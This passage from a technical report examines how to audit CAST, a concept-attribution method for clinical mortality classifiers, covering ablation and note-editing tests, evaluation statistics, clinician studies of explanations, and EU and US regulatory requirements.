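Three entries are particularly hard to explain. A soft abdomen is a normal finding, yet it raises the predicted risk, as does "improvement". The latent that Gemini labeled as major surgical procedures seems to respond to a section heading, and it lowers the risk. The table lists four possible explanations for each entry and a test for each explanation.

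| Explanation | Soft abdomen (+0.21) | Improvement (+0.09) | Surgical heading (−0.12) | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong name | The latent fires on normal examination findings in general | It fires on pressure sores or other wounds | It fires on the operation listed under the heading | Run the latent on new passages |
| Wrong score | Removing the latent doesn't lower the logit | Removing it doesn't lower the logit | Removing it doesn't raise the logit | Ablate the latent in the same notes |
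| Reliance on an artifact | The classifier responds to an abbreviated template | It responds to the stock phrase "since admission" | It responds to the heading itself | Change the wording but not the facts |
| Correlation with illness | Sicker patients have more examinations on record | Only patients who had a problem can improve | Patients admitted for surgery may be less ill | Change the facts but not the format, and compare death rates |

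The test for a wrong score should come first because it takes the least effort. CAST's scores rank the latents well but measure the size of their effects much less accurately, so an entry of +0.09 could turn out considerably smaller under exact ablation. If exact ablation confirms the effect, the next step is to find out what the latent responds to.

The last two explanations can both be true. A template may predict death because sicker patients have longer notes, and the classifier may have learned to use it for that reason. But a pattern can be associated with the outcome in the data without the classifier using it, and *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) tests the two separately. Its program finds surface patterns associated with a label, has a language model edit each pattern out of real texts without changing their meaning, and measures whether the classifier's probability for that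 label falls. On a task of judging whether one sentence contradicts or follows from another, the edits confirmed that BERT used nine of ten patterns. RoBERTa, a similar model trained on the same data, used only six. On a sentiment task, the classifier used none of the patterns.

As a quick check before editing anything, Ravuru and Srivastava also look at texts where the pattern is present but the label is not the one it usually goes with. For CAST, the auditor would take only patients who survived and compare the predicted risk of those with and without "abd: soft" in their notes. A higher risk for patients with the phrase would suggest that the classifier uses it, but those patients might also be sicker, so the auditor would still need to edit the notes.

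**Soft abdomen.** The abbreviations "nt" and "nd" stand for non-tender and non-distended, so the example text describes a normal abdomen. Schwethelm and colleagues found a physical examination in 98.0% of the discharge summaries, so the presence of one can't distinguish many patients. The number or length of the examinations could distinguish more of them, because CAST's score adds up every mention.

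Other research shows that the amount of recorded data reflects how ill a patient is. Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014), in *Hidden in plain sight*, studied 10,000 patients who had received anaesthesia and found that those in the fourth class of a standard scale of physical health had laboratory results on five times as many days as the healthiest patients. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, studied 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals and found that, for 118 of 174 laboratory tests, the time when doctors ordered the test predicted survival more accurately than the result did. Neither study looked at physical examinations, but a clinician's decision to examine the abdomen again may be informative in the same way.

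Three edits would help to separate the explanations:

1. Rewrite the line as "The abdomen was soft and not tender". If the logit falls, the classifier was responding to the abbreviated format.
2. Change the finding to "firm, tender, distended" and keep the format. If the logit stays the same, the classifier is not using the finding.
3. In notes with several examinations, delete all but one. If the logit falls, the classifier may be using the number of examinations as a sign of illness.

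Schwethelm and colleagues also converted the examinations into tables that mark findings for each organ system as normal or abnormal. An auditor can use these tables to check the data by comparing death rates between patients with normal and abnormal abdomens, and between patients with different amounts of recorded findings.

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, describe a further possibility. A model may use a feature that has no connection with the outcome, only to clean up another feature. In their simplest example, the outcome is *y*, and the model sees *x₂*, which is unrelated to *y*, and a contaminated signal:

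x₁ = y − x₂

The best prediction is *x₁* + *x₂*, which equals *y* exactly. Most attribution methods therefore give *x₂* credit, although *x₂* alone does not help predict the outcome. Haufe and colleagues call such a feature a suppressor variable.

CAST could have the same problem because it averages the hidden states within each chunk of a note. A long, routine examination dilutes any signs of illness in the same chunk, and the classifier could compensate by giving routine findings a positive weight. If so, ablating the "soft abdomen" latent would lower the logit because it removes only the compensation. Deleting the examination from the note would also remove the dilution, so the logit would hardly change. If ablation has a clear effect and editing has none, that would suggest the latent is a suppressor.

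**Improvement.** Gemini describes this latent as a sign of a positive response to treatment, but the example text is "area on buttocks has improved since admission". The area is probably a pressure sore, common in patients who can't move much. The auditor could test the latent on "her mood has improved since admission" and on "pressure sore on buttocks unchanged". If it fires only on the second, the name is wrong, and a positive score makes clinical sense. If it fires on the first, the auditor can replace "has improved since admission" with "is better than when she arrived" and check whether the logit changes.

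If the score passes these tests, the most likely explanation is correlation with illness, because a note can record an improvement only if the patient had something to recover from. The important comparison is then between "has improved" and "has not improved" for the same problem. A sensible classifier should assign a higher risk to "has not improved", even if mentioning the problem raises the risk in both cases.

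Schwethelm and colleagues found actual procedures under the surgical heading for only 53.1% of admissions. ClinicalBERT reads text in both directions, so the hidden state at the heading can contain information about the text that follows. The latent may therefore indicate whether the patient had an operation. Patients admitted for planned surgery may well have a better outlook than patients with a severe illness that surgeons can't treat.

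To find out, the auditor can make four versions of each note by keeping the heading or replacing it with neutral text, and by writing either "none" or a minor operation underneath. If the logit changes with the heading, the classifier relies on an artifact. If it changes with the text underneath, the classifier uses clinical information, and the latent needs a better name. Searching for the exact heading will miss some notes, because de-identifying MIMIC-IV also deleted parts of some headings.

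### Removing artifacts from the classifier

The right response depends on the explanation. A wrong name should be corrected, and a wrong score should be replaced with the measured effect of ablation. If the classifier relies on an artifact, the classifier needs to be changed. The hardest case is a pattern that correlates with illness, because it is informative at this hospital but may not be at another. Mu and Chen acknowledge that artifacts and features of the clinical workflow can carry valid clinical information, and recommend that experts review what CAST suppresses.

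CAST's repair is to subtract artifacts from the hidden states during fine-tuning. If *S* is the set of suppressed latents, the upper layers receive

h̃ = h − (sum of z·d over all latents in *S*)

at every token. The upper layers therefore learn to predict mortality without these contributions. *S* contains every latent that met the strict labelling rule, however small its effect. *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning* (2025) introduced the general approach for language models, and reports that it can reduce a model's sensitivity to misleading cues. In CAST, the surgical heading has probably escaped suppression, because Gemini described the latent as a clinical concept.

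Mu and Chen made eight comparisons between CAST and ordinary fine-tuning, covering two language models, two layers and two types of sparse autoencoder (TopK and Matryoshka). They tested each difference using 10,000 random resamples of the test set. The tests are one-sided, so a p-value below 0.05 means CAST was significantly better, and one above 0.95 means it was significantly worse.

| Measure | CAST better | CAST worse |
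|---|---|---|
| F1 at the fixed threshold of 0.5 | 5 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| F1 at a threshold tuned on separate data | 0 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
| AUROC | 4 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
| PR-AUC (average precision across all levels of recall) | 0 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
| Calibration, on all three measures used | 7 of 8 | 1 of 8 |

None of the five large gains in F1 remains when each model uses its best threshold. All the models overestimate the risk, so too many survivors score above 0.5 after ordinary fine-tuning. Lowering the probabilities improves F1 at that threshold even if the model is no better at distinguishing survivors from patients who die. With Clinical-Longformer at layer 11, for example, CAST with a TopK dictionary raised F1 from 0.18 to 0.28 at a threshold of 0.5, but only from 0.33 to 0.34 at the best threshold.

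Calibration improved most consistently, though from a poor starting point. One measure of it is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, where lower is better. CAST's best Brier score is 0.051. Giving every patient the same risk of 3.6% would score 0.035, although it would be useless for finding patients at risk. Mu and Chen don't compare CAST with standard recalibration methods, which might achieve as much.

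The improvement in AUROC is better evidence that CAST changed what the classifier learned, but it was significant in only half of the comparisons. PR-AUC did not improve significantly in any of them, and it is more relevant when deaths are rare because it depends more on the patients with the highest predicted risk.

### Whether suppression removed shortcuts

Removing a shortcut that works at one hospital should, if anything, lower the score on that hospital's notes, so a better score there is not evidence that CAST has removed one. The gain may instead come from simplifying the hidden states in general. Mu and Chen tried to rule this out with an ablation, blocking equal numbers of artifact latents and mortality-related latents in ClinicalBERT at layer 11. Blocking the artifact latents improved F1 and PR-AUC, while blocking the mortality-related latents made both worse.

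This shows that the two groups of latents differ and that Gemini's labels carry some information. But although the groups contain the same number of latents, they may differ in how often or how strongly those latents fire, so blocking the mortality-related ones may simply have removed more information. Without a comparison group of random latents, the experiment also can't show that the improvement came specifically from removing artifacts. In the resampling tests, the gain in PR-AUC at this layer was not significant for either type of sparse autoencoder.

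A simpler repair is to delete the artifacts from the text before training. Mu and Chen tried this too, and for ClinicalBERT at layer 11 it was about as good as CAST with a TopK dictionary at telling patients apart:

| Model and layer | AUROC, ordinary fine-tuning | AUROC, artifacts deleted from the text | AUROC, CAST with TopK |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClinicalBERT, layer 11 | 0.832 | 0.855 | 0.858 |
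| ClinicalBERT, layer 8 | 0.825 | 0.823 | 0.843 |
| Clinical-Longformer, layer 11 | 0.867 | 0.857 | 0.874 |
| Clinical-Longformer, layer 8 | 0.856 | 0.837 | 0.852 |

In the other three settings, deleting artifacts lowered the AUROC slightly. This could mean that the deleted text had been a useful shortcut, or that the deletion removed clinical information. CAST had the higher AUROC in all four settings, though Mu and Chen don't test whether these differences are significant. An advantage of deleting text is that anyone can inspect what was removed. But deletion requires finding the artifacts first, and *Clinical Note Bloat Reduction for Efficient LLM Use* notes that its own tool for this depends on the metadata and structure of a hospital's records.

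Mu and Chen also illustrate the repair with one patient. Suppressing artifacts corrected a confident false alarm and preserved the activations of clinical concepts. Those activations could not have changed, because the frozen lower layers and the sparse autoencoder compute them before the subtraction. A count of the errors that suppression corrected and the errors it introduced would be more informative than a single case.

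All the published runs use the same random seed. The resampling tests measure how much the results depend on which patients are in the test set, which includes only about 270 deaths, but not how much they would change if the models were trained again with a different seed. Differences of 0.01 or 0.02 in AUROC could plausibly come from the seed alone. Repeating each run with five or ten seeds would show whether they do.

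All the notes also come from one hospital. Mu and Chen tested their classifiers on 42,548 older notes from MIMIC-III, and in every setting the best version of CAST had a higher F1 at the fixed threshold than ordinary fine-tuning. But they chose the best of three versions after seeing the results. For Clinical-Longformer at layer 8, all three versions had a lower AUROC than ordinary fine-tuning. MIMIC-III covers 2001 to 2012 and MIMIC-IV begins in 2008, so some of the test notes may describe hospital stays that were also in the training data. Mu and Chen say the MIMIC-III evaluation is not a test of how CAST performs on a different kind of data.

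An auditor could test whether suppression removes a shortcut by adding the surgical heading's latent to the suppressed set and retraining the classifier. The auditor would also train control classifiers with a random latent of similar activity suppressed instead, then replace the heading with neutral text in the test notes and measure how much each classifier's logits change. If the repair works, the logits should change less in the repaired classifier than in the controls, and the repaired classifier should also do better on notes from a hospital that doesn't use the heading.

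## Using concept attributions in clinical oversight and under the law

Concept attributions could help developers, hospitals, clinicians and patients, but each group has different questions and therefore needs different tests. If a classifier relies on a section heading, only a developer can retrain it. A hospital can stop using the classifier or change how staff respond to it, a clinician can disregard an alert, and a patient can contest a decision.

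CAST isn't ready for any of these uses in patient care. Mu and Chen call it a research-stage framework intended for research and auditing. They rule out using it in clinical decisions without further validation, approval and compliance review.

### Who would use the scores, and what to test first

| User | Question | Tests needed first |
|---|---|---|
| Developer before release | Does the classifier rely on artifacts? | Names on new passages, ablation of related latents together, edited notes, notes from another hospital |
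| Hospital committee | Has the classifier started to behave differently here? | Names and ablation on the hospital's own notes, repeated when templates or software change |
| Clinician with one alert | What raised this patient's score? | Exact ablation in this patient's note |
| Patient or regulator | Would the prediction have been different without this statement? | An edited copy of the note, run on the version of the classifier that made the prediction |

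Mu and Chen suggest that developers use the scores to decide which latents experts should review. Experts could then check the few hundred most influential latents instead of all 8,192. This is the least demanding use because only the order of the scores has to be right, and CAST's order closely matched the order from exact ablation. Developers should still add a random sample of low-ranked latents, in case the fast score ranks some important ones too low.

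A hospital committee could use the scores as an early warning. At the death rate in the mortality dataset, a hospital that discharges 200 intensive-care patients a month would see about seven deaths within 30 days, too few for the committee to detect a decline in accuracy quickly. The scores are available as soon as a clinician writes the note. If a new template drops the line "activity status: ambulatory - independent", CAST's mobility latents may stop firing that day. The committee would then know which notes to edit and test, though the change wouldn't prove that the predictions had become worse, since the patients may have changed too.

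The committee should not expect clinicians to notice the problem. In the *Doctors vs. Algorithms* experiments, physicians struggled to learn from evidence that contradicted an AI system's suggestions. The setting was simpler than a ward because physicians only chose whether to give a treatment, and the researchers did not say whether anyone had validated the system.

A clinician reviewing a single alert needs the sizes of the concept scores to be accurate as well as their order, but CAST's fast scores had an average relative error of 38%. Exact ablation of the 20 highest-ranked concepts would remove this error for those concepts and, at the speed Mu and Chen report, would take less than a second per note.

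*Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026) observes that patients' idea of enough transparency rarely matches a model card, a standard summary of a model's purpose, data and performance. A list of latents and logits would probably suit them even less. A more useful explanation might be: "The program rated your risk as high mainly because your notes mention palliative chemotherapy. Without that passage, it would have rated your risk as average." The hospital can say this only after removing the passage and running the classifier again.

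### Whether explanations help clinicians catch a faulty model

The largest experiment on this question used chest X-rays. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely each of pneumonia, heart failure and COPD was to be a cause. They saw two cases without AI and six with a model's predictions, three of them from a deliberately biased model. About half of the participants also saw an explanation of each prediction.

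The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes AI explanations that were heatmaps of the X-ray. One biased model predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over, and its heatmap highlighted signs of low bone density, which are irrelevant to pneumonia. The clinicians' accuracy was 73.0% without AI, and the table shows how it changed with AI, in percentage points.

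| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heatmaps recovered only 2.3 of the points lost to the biased model. The 95% confidence interval runs from −2.7 to +7.2, so a moderate benefit or a small harm remains possible. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites the 9.1-point loss with heatmaps in a passage arguing that transparency can be counterproductive. But the loss was larger without heatmaps, so this experiment is evidence that explanations failed to help, not that they made clinicians worse.

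Later studies of medical images also found little benefit from explanations. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) asked ten clinicians to estimate the age of a fetus from 65 ultrasound images, first alone, then with a model's estimate, and finally with an explanation that compared the image with parts of the model's training images. The average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with the estimate, and to 14.3 with the explanation. The last improvement was not statistically significant, and practice could account for it because the explanations always came last.

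Nicolson and colleagues also measured appropriate reliance, or how often clinicians followed the model when its estimate was better than their own and ignored it when it was worse. The rate was 65.8% without explanations and 69.2% with them, again not a significant difference. The clinicians' confidence rose by a small but significant amount. Individual responses to the explanations varied widely. After seeing them, one participant went from agreeing with the model on 49% of images to 98%, while another went from 97% to 69%.

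*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a similar result for 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the model's prediction. Adding a heatmap raised it to 88.5%, but this further gain was not significant.

However, *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, describes an experiment in which explanations helped clinicians accept correct recommendations and reject incorrect ones. The review also lists this experiment among three that linked reliance on AI to problems such as over-reliance or confirmation bias. Another review, *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, found that explanations had less consistent effects than the correctness of the advice. Incorrect advice lowered clinicians' performance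 in nine of ten studies.

No published experiment with clinicians appears to have tested concept explanations of clinical notes. Such explanations might work better than heatmaps. A clinician looking at a highlighted bone has to infer that the model is using age, whereas a concept explanation could list "aged 80 or over" as the main reason for predicting pneumonia. This advantage would disappear if the concept's name were wrong.

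Concept explanations could also discourage checking. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) studied physicians who answered written dermatology cases with the help of a language model that cites its sources. It concludes that a citation can replace the scrutiny it is meant to encourage, although further experiments are needed to separate the effect of citations from that of correct answers. The ICD codes beside CAST's concepts could reassure readers in the same way, even though some mean the opposite of the text.

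Clinicians may also prefer the explanation that matches what they already believe. *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* reports interviews with critical care staff about explanations of predictive alerts. One senior doctor judged the methods by plausibility, favouring one because "it fits with my ground truth". A hospital that chose its explanation method by asking staff which one made most sense might select the one that best hides the classifier's reliance on templates.

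A direct test is to show clinicians false explanations. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* did this in ten cases by shuffling the links between features and their contributions without telling the clinicians. A study of CAST could give one group the real scores, a second group scores shuffled between concepts, and a third group only the predicted risk. Some of the predictions should come from a classifier trained to rely on a section heading. If the group with real scores rejects no more of the false alarms than the group with shuffled scores, the real scores are not helping clinicians catch these errors. The insulin study measured the effect of explanations with an index that combines accuracy and confidence. A study of CAST should report the two separately, because greater confidence in a wrong prediction is harmful.

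Such a study would need many participants. Even with 457 clinicians, Jabbour and colleagues' confidence interval was almost ten percentage points wide.

### The dispute over explanation in medicine

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued in 2021 that current explanation methods can't justify individual clinical decisions. Their main reason is that readers have to interpret the explanations themselves. A heatmap over a lung doesn't show which feature there affected the prediction, and a doctor will tend to assume it was the one a doctor would have looked for. The explanation can also be wrong, usually by an unknown amount. They recommend thorough validation of the model instead, and see explanations as more useful for finding faults in a system than for reassuring a doctor about one patient.

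Concept attributions address part of this objection. They name what the classifier found, and ablation and edited notes can measure the error for a single patient. But the name is a new source of error, and the doctor may still read too much into it. More fundamentally, even a perfectly faithful attribution shows why the classifier gave a high score, not whether the score is right. Suppose palliative chemotherapy raised a patient's predicted risk, but the patient is taking a new drug that appeared in none of the classifier's training notes. Attributing the score to palliative chemotherapy would be correct, but the prediction could still be badly wrong.

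Some critics go further and doubt that doctors need explanations at all. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* collects arguments on both sides, including the view that clinicians do not need a detailed account of each recommendation if they are satisfied that the technology is accurate and reliable. Rizzo and colleagues argue instead that even the most accurate opaque model should not be used without a way of explaining it, because nobody can be certain which features it has learned. Their example is an image classifier that recognises huskies by the snow around them.

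Validation at other hospitals would expose many such shortcuts. But it wouldn't show which features the classifier relied on, and it would miss a shortcut that works at all the hospitals tested, perhaps because they use the same record software. Concept attributions are a poor replacement for validation, but they are useful alongside it because they can suggest what to look for in both cases.

Rudin raised a different objection in 2019, arguing that for high-stakes decisions developers should build models that people can understand instead of explaining opaque ones afterwards. An explanation that always agreed with the opaque model could replace it, and any other explanation is sometimes wrong. Rudin also argued that simple models are often just as accurate when the data consist of meaningful variables such as age or blood pressure.

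The argument about replacement applies best to explanations that imitate a model with a simpler one. Each CAST score covers only one concept in one note, and an auditor can check it by ablation. The argument about accuracy is also weaker for free text, where the meaningful variables have to be extracted first. The strict concept bottleneck described earlier lost most of its accuracy on medical codes. That is only one result, so a developer who has not yet chosen a model should train an interpretable one and measure how much accuracy it loses.

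### What European law requires

Neither the European rules nor the American ones described below require concept attributions or a test of faithfulness.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions that a "deployer", such as a hospital, makes on the basis of a high-risk AI system's output (Springlex, *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, 2024). The right applies when a decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then give them "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision.

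A hospital could therefore comply by explaining that a high score led a doctor to review the case and describing what the doctor then considered. If it chose to include concept attributions and they named the wrong concept, one could argue that the explanation was not "meaningful", but the article sets no standard of accuracy.

The right also applies only to systems listed in Annex III of the Act, which includes emergency triage, eligibility for public healthcare services and the pricing of health insurance. Most clinical prediction software is instead high-risk under Annex I, because it is a medical device that needs an outside assessment. A tool that predicts death after discharge would normally belong to this group, so Article 86 would not apply to it. A classifier that only assigns billing codes may fall outside both annexes.

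The starting date is unclear too. *Article 86* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives 2 August 2026, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, left the article unchanged. But the same regulation postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk to 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I. Article 86 applies only to high-risk systems, so a hospital could argue that nobody can use the right before December 2027.

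The duties for high-risk systems start on the same two dates. Providers will have to manage risks, document the system, keep logs, and give deployers the information they need to interpret its output. They must also design the system so that people can oversee it and stay aware of their tendency to over-rely on it. Attributions could help with several of these duties. A developer who includes them in the instructions for use should state their measured error, because a hospital that accepts them without question may oversee the system less well than one that has no explanations.

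Several details affect when and how an audit takes place:

- **Older systems.** The duties apply to a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after the starting date. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.
- **Overlap with device law.** As Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out in a marked-up copy of the Act, the European Commission can limit some duties where product law already gives equal protection. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify which ones.
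- **Research.** The Act exempts systems that developers build and use solely for scientific research, which would cover CAST in its present form.
- **Data on ethnicity.** Developers and hospitals may process sensitive personal data to detect bias if this is strictly necessary and they meet conditions on security, access and deletion. An auditor needs such data to compare a classifier's behaviour between ethnic groups.
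- **Suppliers.** A company that supplies a component of a high-risk system must agree in writing to give the provider the necessary information and technical access. An auditor can't compute CAST's scores without access to the hidden states, so this agreement should cover them. Most free and open-source components are exempt.

### What American rules ask for

Since 2016, the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has exempted some clinical decision support software from regulation as a medical device. Among other conditions, the software must let a health professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that the professional need not rely primarily on them. A developer might offer concept attributions as that basis. Inaccurate but convincing attributions would appear to meet the condition while defeating its purpose. Jabbour and colleagues' experiment with biased models shows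 how hard such a review can be, even when the explanation points to the fault. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) revised its guidance on the exemption in January 2026.

A 2024 rule from the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) covers predictive tools in certified health record software. Developers must tell users what a tool they supply is for, what data they trained it on and how they tested its validity and fairness. The rule does not require explanations of single predictions. In December 2025, ONC proposed removing these requirements, so a hospital should check whether they still apply before relying on the information.

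Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination in federally funded health care. Under a 2024 rule, hospitals must make reasonable efforts to find out which of their decision support tools use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as inputs, and to reduce the resulting risk of discrimination. Discharge summaries usually state the patient's age and sex, so a classifier that reads them arguably uses both. Attributions can show that a classifier responds to such a concept, but low scores don't prove that it ignores the concept, as Ahsan and Wallace's experiments on race showed. A hospital should therefore also test the classifier on edited notes.

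### What an audit file should contain

An audit is much more convincing if another team can repeat it. The table lists what that team would need and gives the details for CAST where Mu and Chen publish them.

| Item | What to record | In CAST |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | Weights, version, random seed, method of splitting notes, decision threshold | ClinicalBERT or Clinical-Longformer, seed 42, threshold of 0.5 or tuned |
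| Sparse autoencoder | Weights, layer, type, size, training text | Layer 8 or 11, 8,192 latents, 64 active per token, 100,000 training steps |
| Names | Language model, prompt, settings, example passages, every answer | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite at temperature 0.3, ten passages, three runs |
| Suppressed latents | The full list and the rule for choosing them | The rule and some examples |
| Scores | Formula, baseline, scale, method of averaging, number of notes where each latent is active | First-order score from zero, on the logit, averaged over notes where the latent is active |
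| Tests | Pass marks, choice of notes and latents, edited notes, controls, failures | 30 notes, about 180 latents in each |
| Decision | Exact text of the note, date, logit, what staff saw and what they did | Not applicable |

The file should contain the language model's answers as well as its settings, because the settings alone aren't enough to reproduce the concept names. Temperature controls how much a model's answers vary, and at 0.3 a second run can produce different descriptions. Mu and Chen also used Gemini through an online service, and a company can change or withdraw a hosted model. Saving the weights of the classifier and the sparse autoencoder is just as important, because training again with another seed can produce a different dictionary.

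The exact text matters because clinicians correct and extend notes. If a patient contests a decision six months later, the current version of the note may not produce the score the doctor saw.

The example passages and edited notes contain patients' records, so the hospital has to restrict access to them. Other research teams need their own permission to use MIMIC notes, and Mu and Chen say that any code or models they release will exclude patient text. An auditor can still publish the notes' identifiers and a program that makes each edit, so that anyone with access to the notes can recreate the test set.

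Before closing the audit, the auditor should give the file to a colleague who has not worked on it and ask them to reproduce the scores of ten notes from it. If the colleague's scores differ from the recorded ones, something is missing from the file.
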